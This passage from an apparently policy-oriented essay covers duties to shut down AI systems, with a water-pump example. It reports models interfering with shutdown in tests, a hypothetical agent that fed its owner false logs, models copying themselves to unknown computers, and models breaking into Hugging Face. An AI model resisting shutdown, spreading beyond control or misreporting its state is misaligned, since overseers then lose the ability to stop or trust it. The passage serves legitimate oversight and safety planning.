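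Each water company that runs its own copy still has to terminate it, and can do so completely. How useful the duty is therefore depends on how many holders learn about the fault and act. If 1,990 of the 2,000 holders deleted their copies by noon, the remaining ten copies could still cause serious trouble.

The duty doesn't cover private individuals, and it fails if the model has copied itself to a computer whose owner doesn't know it is there. Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting power is unlikely to work if an agent can move to new computers faster than people can find it and issue an order.

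Governments might then consider measures that no company could take. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three for use against an AI that has spread across the world and threatens imminent catastrophe: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools to counter it. The first two would also harm hospitals, banks and water companies whose own systems were working properly. A duty on institutions can't sensibly require measures like these.

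Published weights also have benefits. A water company with its own copy can keep its pumps running if the developer goes bankrupt or a foreign government orders a shutdown. Outside researchers can look for faults before an accident.

### Whether models accept being shut down

A stop command can fail because the model interferes with it. *AI Shutdown Resistance* (2026), an opinion article in Common Dreams, compared today's models with HAL 9000, the computer that an astronaut disconnects in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and warned that real systems might be harder to shut down.

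Palisade Research, an American non-profit, published the best-known tests in 2025. It gave 13 models simple tasks in more than 100,000 trials and told them that a shutdown would come before they finished. Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of trials, even when explicitly told not to. The rates varied widely between models and depended on the wording of the instructions.

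Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind had examined an earlier round of these tests and doubted that the models were trying to preserve themselves. They thought the models had conflicting instructions, to finish a task and to allow a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing it. When the researchers made clear that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested complied every time.

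This explanation is convincing for the models they examined, but Palisade's later results show that an explicit instruction is not always enough. The tests used artificial tasks, and developers have since released newer models, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a current system would interfere with shutdown in ordinary use.

For an institution with a duty to terminate, why a model blocks a stop command matters less than whether it stops. A pump model that blocks the command because of an error about its priorities is still running. The safest response is a switch that the model can neither change nor disable. Such a switch will work whether or not the model complies, as long as it controls every copy of the model.

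### A trigger set in advance

People may also hesitate to use a switch that works. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* compares this problem to the OpenAI board's dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He returned within a week. The comparison is loose because Altman had the support of employees and investors, but a popular AI system would also have customers and investors supporting it.

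*Can we just pull the plug?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It by campaigners who fear that advanced AI will destroy humanity, argues that companies are reluctant to switch off a source of revenue and find reasons to dismiss warning signs. There was no clear counterexample in the summer of 2026, because Anthropic withdrew its two products under a government order and the model that OpenAI deactivated on its own initiative was not for sale.

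A workable duty should therefore define its trigger before an incident, such as the limit of five rejected commands in an hour in the pump example. The data centres in Virginia already use a similar rule when they leave the grid after a set number of voltage disturbances. Another good feature is that some switch over automatically but need a person to reconnect them. A model that passed its limit could likewise stop at once and stay off until somebody investigated.

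The same data centres show how a trigger can go wrong. The chair of PJM's operating committee said they were too sensitive and had disconnected too early. If forty water companies used the same low threshold, a harmless software update could make them all lose pump control at once. The firm should test the threshold against past faults before relying on it.

OpenAI has moved further towards automated shutdown since its models broke into Hugging Face. According to Axios, it wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which could act faster than a committee. *Can't we just unplug it?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes faster shutdown of servers or data centres as perhaps "a minor palliative" if AI abilities grow faster than people expect. That is a reason to set the shutdown trigger early, while ordinary controls still mostly work.

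### Rehearsal, fallback and proof

An untested shutdown procedure may fail for a trivial reason. The engineer with the password may be on holiday, or the cloud provider may not accept a shutdown request by telephone. An institution should practise the whole sequence at least once a year, including at night or on a weekend, and measure how long it takes. The exercise should include the outside companies whose help the institution would need. Their contracts should oblige them to act, since an informal promise won't be much use outside working hours.

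Organisations that depend on the system also need to rehearse working without it. McEachran advised them to plan for the disruption that a kill switch could cause. A water company, for example, would need enough trained staff to work the pumps by hand through a weekend. Buying a second AI product is a weaker fallback, because it may use the same underlying model and stop at the same time. A company that can't run its pumps without AI for even a day isn't ready to give AI control of them.

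Finally, the institution has to check that the system has stopped, and it should not rely on the system's own reports, since the agent in the Brown scenario reassured its owner with false logs. The pump firm could ask the data centre operator whether the model's servers were still working and the water companies whether commands were still arriving. It should also check whether anyone was still using the cancelled passwords. An outside inspector could repeat these checks before the firm restarted anything.

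When a model's weights have been published, these checks can confirm that a particular institution has stopped its own copies, but not that every copy has stopped. A law should therefore place the same duty to terminate on every institution that runs a copy. It should also require the developer to account for the copies it controls and warn the other holders it can identify. Before the developer publishes the weights, the law should require it to show why the remaining risk is acceptable.
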